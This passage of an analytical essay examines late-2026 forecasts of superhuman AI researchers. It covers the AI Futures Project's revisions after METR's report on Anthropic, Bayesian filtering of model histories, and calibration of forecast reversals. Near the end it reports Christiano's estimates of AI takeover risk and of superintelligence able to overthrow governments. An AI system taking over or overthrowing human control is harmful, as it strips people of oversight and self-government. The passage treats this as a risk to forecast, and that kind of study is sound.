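Most of these seven dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent evidence. The methods rely heavily on information from Anthropic, either through METR or through the company's own staff and graphs. Davidson's model starts from the software-only singularity, which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. The agreement among the dates does show that the forecast doesn't depend on one way of extending the trend. The straight-line extrapolation is the best support for this because it gives a date in 2027 without assuming further acceleration.

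### Filtering simulated histories

The AI Futures Model draws its uncertain inputs at random, simulates a history of AI progress from them, and repeats this many times. The group kept only the histories that matched the acceleration inferred from METR's report, without changing the inputs' distributions. The forecast is the spread of SAR dates among the histories that remain.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 histories, of which 37 match:

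| When the SAR arrives | Histories | Histories that match | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 50 | 20 | 5% | 54% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 250 | 10 | 25% | 27% |
| After 2030 | 700 | 7 | 70% | 19% |

This method applies Bayes' rule using likelihood ratios calculated from the simulations, so forecasters don't have to choose them. Fast histories match the evidence 40 percent of the time and the slowest ones 1 percent of the time, so most of the matching histories are fast.

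Requiring histories to match an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027. When Lifland and colleagues also required them to match 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. In most histories that matched only the November figure, AI's contribution had been growing faster than the May figure allows, so adding that figure removed many of the fastest-growing histories. AI's contribution is the part of the acceleration above 1, so if the acceleration rose from 1.2 to 1.7, the contribution grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. In a history that went from 1.1 to 1.7, it grew sevenfold. Another six months at the same rates would bring the total acceleration to about 3.5 in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

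Filtering is unreliable when almost none of the model's histories match the evidence. The few that survive come from the extreme end of the model's assumptions, where there was the least reason to trust it. In the median surviving history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That fits badly with METR's finding that none of its AI-designed evaluations were useful, and with the two AI-written papers that expert reviewers rejected.

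It is also hard to trust both METR's figure of 1.7 and the February 2027 date that the model produced from it. The model gave only a 4 percent chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more, so anyone who trusted that probability should have doubted METR's figure. Even if METR's findings were ten times as likely with a true acceleration that high as with a lower one, the probability would rise to only 29 percent. A forecaster could accept METR's figure by rejecting the 4 percent, but would then have less reason to believe a date from the same model. The group seems to have recognised at least part of this problem, since it listed possible reasons why its model had been wrong and didn't simply adopt February 2027 as its forecast.

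### The forecasts and their condition

The November update reports that all its forecasters now think an SAR will likely arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the possibility of one lowers the overall chances. For example, if an SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown big enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 45 percent.

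The second of those numbers may be harder to estimate. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) compares the claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* with what happened. The technical predictions mostly held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. A good record on capabilities is therefore a weak reason to trust a forecaster's guess about whether governments will intervene.

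The TED-AI forecast also depends on the step from an SAR to TED-AI, which METR didn't investigate. If an SAR has a 65 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI has a 50 percent chance by the same deadline, TED-AI would have to follow within months in about three quarters of the cases where an SAR arrives. Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines usually doubt exactly this step, because AI may need data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. METR's report shouldn't change their minds about that. It can raise the estimated chance of TED-AI in 2027 only by raising the estimated chance of an early SAR.

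### Was the revision proportionate?

Much depends on the estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, which outsiders can barely check. A published curve supports the 1.9, but there is far less public evidence for the 80 percent or for the 1.7 derived from it. 凤凰网 reports that the AI Futures Project itself drew this distinction. Anthropic withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress and key research inputs. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* says that deciding how much of METR's report to believe takes a lot of guesswork. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

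The missing evidence should make the update smaller, as the sceptics say, but not zero, because METR's staff saw the evidence and had expected a smaller acceleration. In the earlier ranking of observations, a large acceleration of AI research had a 60 percent chance in the fast world and 10 percent in the slow one, a ratio of 6. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the report has a flaw outsiders can't see, and that a flawed report would find this much acceleration 30 percent of the time in either world. The chances of such a finding become 51 percent in the fast world and 16 percent in the slow one, and the ratio falls to about 3.

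Tadepalli also suggests that more compute for experiments could explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments as they become more productive. According to Tadepalli, a model by Greenblatt implies that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for AI and everything else. Some of the extra compute might be attributable to AI, which made it worth buying, but a company can't keep raising its budget faster than the trend forever.

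Tadepalli's other main argument concerns the staff polls. Even a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its frontier AI, which is very hard to believe. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, in which the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to make overall progress 10 to 12 percent faster. But the survey compares frontier AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Researchers at another company may also get less from their AI than Anthropic's do.

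A forecaster who wants a defensible number should write down one ratio for each source, with a reason. These ratios are illustrative:

| Evidence | Ratio for an SAR by the end of 2027 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report and everything derived from it | 3 | Well-informed judgement, but heavily redacted |
| OpenAI's faster-falling pretraining loss | 1.3 | Separate data, but automation was only part of the cause |
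| The run of mathematical proofs | 1.2 | Forecasters had already counted much of it |
| AI's failures at open-ended research | 0.7 | An SAR needs good research judgement |

The ratios multiply to about 3.3, which raises a 20 percent forecast to 45 percent. If the forecaster also gives a 20 percent chance that this method is misguided, and would return to the original forecast in that case, the final forecast is 40 percent. Someone who counted METR's report, the AI Futures dates, Cotra's explainer and Christiano's warnings as four separate ratios of 3 would reach 95 percent.

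Whether the evidence justifies "likely in 2027" depends on each forecaster's starting probability. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that an SAR would arrive before 2029. If about 35 points of that fell before 2028, the same ratios would bring him to 64 percent, so his revision looks reasonable. Lifland's median had been around 2030. Starting from 20 percent, he would need a ratio of nearly 5 to reach 55 percent, which seems somewhat too large for this evidence alone. He and his colleagues mention many other influences on the forecast, but a reader can't tell how much each one contributed.

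### Updating late and updating too far

In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz argues that the change came late, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate of 1.9 added little for anyone who already believed Anthropic's later estimate of about 1.7 for the overall acceleration. With AI's share held at 80 percent, the acceleration attributable to AI rises only from about 1.6 to 1.7. METR did provide an outside check and the 80 percent figure itself, so a forecaster who had half believed Anthropic still had reason to update in November, though by less than many people did.

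Mowshowitz also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, but not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The practical advice is to make plans that can succeed whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

Christiano's November predictions are about more dangerous systems. He sees a 1 in 3 chance, without any slowdown, that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two estimates are consistent if a takeover would follow in roughly 30 percent of the cases where one became possible.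 Christiano also puts the chance of a takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but that estimate isn't limited to the next year.

Christiano's argument for speed is largely an analogy with mathematics. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says AI brought more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but companies are also putting much more effort into automating it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's recommendation as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready. A forecaster could accept Christiano's 1 in 3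 and still disagree with the 10 percent, since the 10 percent also depends on how such a system would behave.

### The AI 2027 authors' dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario. News reports often say instead that the group predicted 2027, retreated from it, and then returned to it.

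| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Changes in model or judgement | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | About 2030 | Mid-2032 | Better modelling of AI's effect on research, the main cause | A smaller cause |
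| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Kokotajlo lowered the target horizon | Revised METR tasks and newly tested models |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods added | Surveys of uplift |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 | New extrapolations | METR's report on Anthropic |

The rows aren't all directly comparable. An SAR is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, so the last change is larger than it looks. Lifland moved from expecting the easier milestone in 2030 to expecting the harder one in 2027. In August the group also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Only some authors had assumed this before, so part of the August change could come from the clarification.

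Forecasters should record the reason for each change when they make it, as the December 2025 revision shows. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* quotes Kokotajlo explaining on X that development was going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. But most of the delay in the forecast came from the better modelling described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, so someone who read only the post would have mistaken slower development for the main cause.

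### What the reversals say about calibration

Kokotajlo's date moved about two years later and then came back to slightly before where it started. That looks bad, but reversals are normal when evidence is mixed. Calibration means that events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time, and there is a rule for how much a calibrated forecast should move before the answer is known:

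expected sum of squared moves = p × (1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 20 percent, the expected sum of squared changes is 0.16. A ten-point move contributes 0.01, so the forecaster should expect the equivalent of sixteen such moves. Four revisions in twenty months are well within that. A 30-point move contributes 0.09, and someone who regularly made four of those on questions that started at 20 percent would be overreacting.

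One large jump like Lifland's isn't proof of a mistake either, because a calibrated forecaster could easily make one by chance. Lifland's August percentiles imply roughly a 20 percent chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. By November he thought even an SAR was likely by then. A calibrated forecast of 20 percent should climb to 55 percent at some point in at most 36 percent of cases (20 ÷ 55). If it climbed that high more often, and 55 percent of those events happened, then events first given a 20 percent chance would happen more than 20 percent of the time.

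The December reversal is a bigger concern because it came from corrections to the model. If corrections can move a date by years, the earlier range should have been wide enough to allow for them. Eleven months later came a result to which the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance. If METR's estimate is right, this suggests that the range was still too narrow on the early side. Nobody can score the dates yet, but Lifland and Kokotajlo can score the scenario's intermediate predictions. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace of progress from 65 to about 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

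### Comparison with other forecasters

An aggregate of the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold, cited in the December 2025 model post, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. AGI is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, which Lifland didn't expect until 2032, so the platforms' forecast implied faster progress than his did at the time. Those numbers predate METR's report by eleven months, so they aren't evidence of how a wider group would have reacted to it.

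Individual forecasts from November 2026 still differ a lot:

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | End of 2027 | Likely |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | End of 2027 | 35 to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | End of 2028 | Above 50% |
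| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | End of 2028 | About 20% |

Christiano's estimate is close to the bottom of the group's range for TED-AI, although the system he describes is probably more capable. The clearest disagreement is between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who were answering the same question. Patel found, however, that neither considered the gap enormous and that both thought even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan. These six rows aren't a representative panel, because people who publish forecasts about AI tend to be those who think it matters most. They also read one another's work, so averaging their numbers would count METR's report several times.
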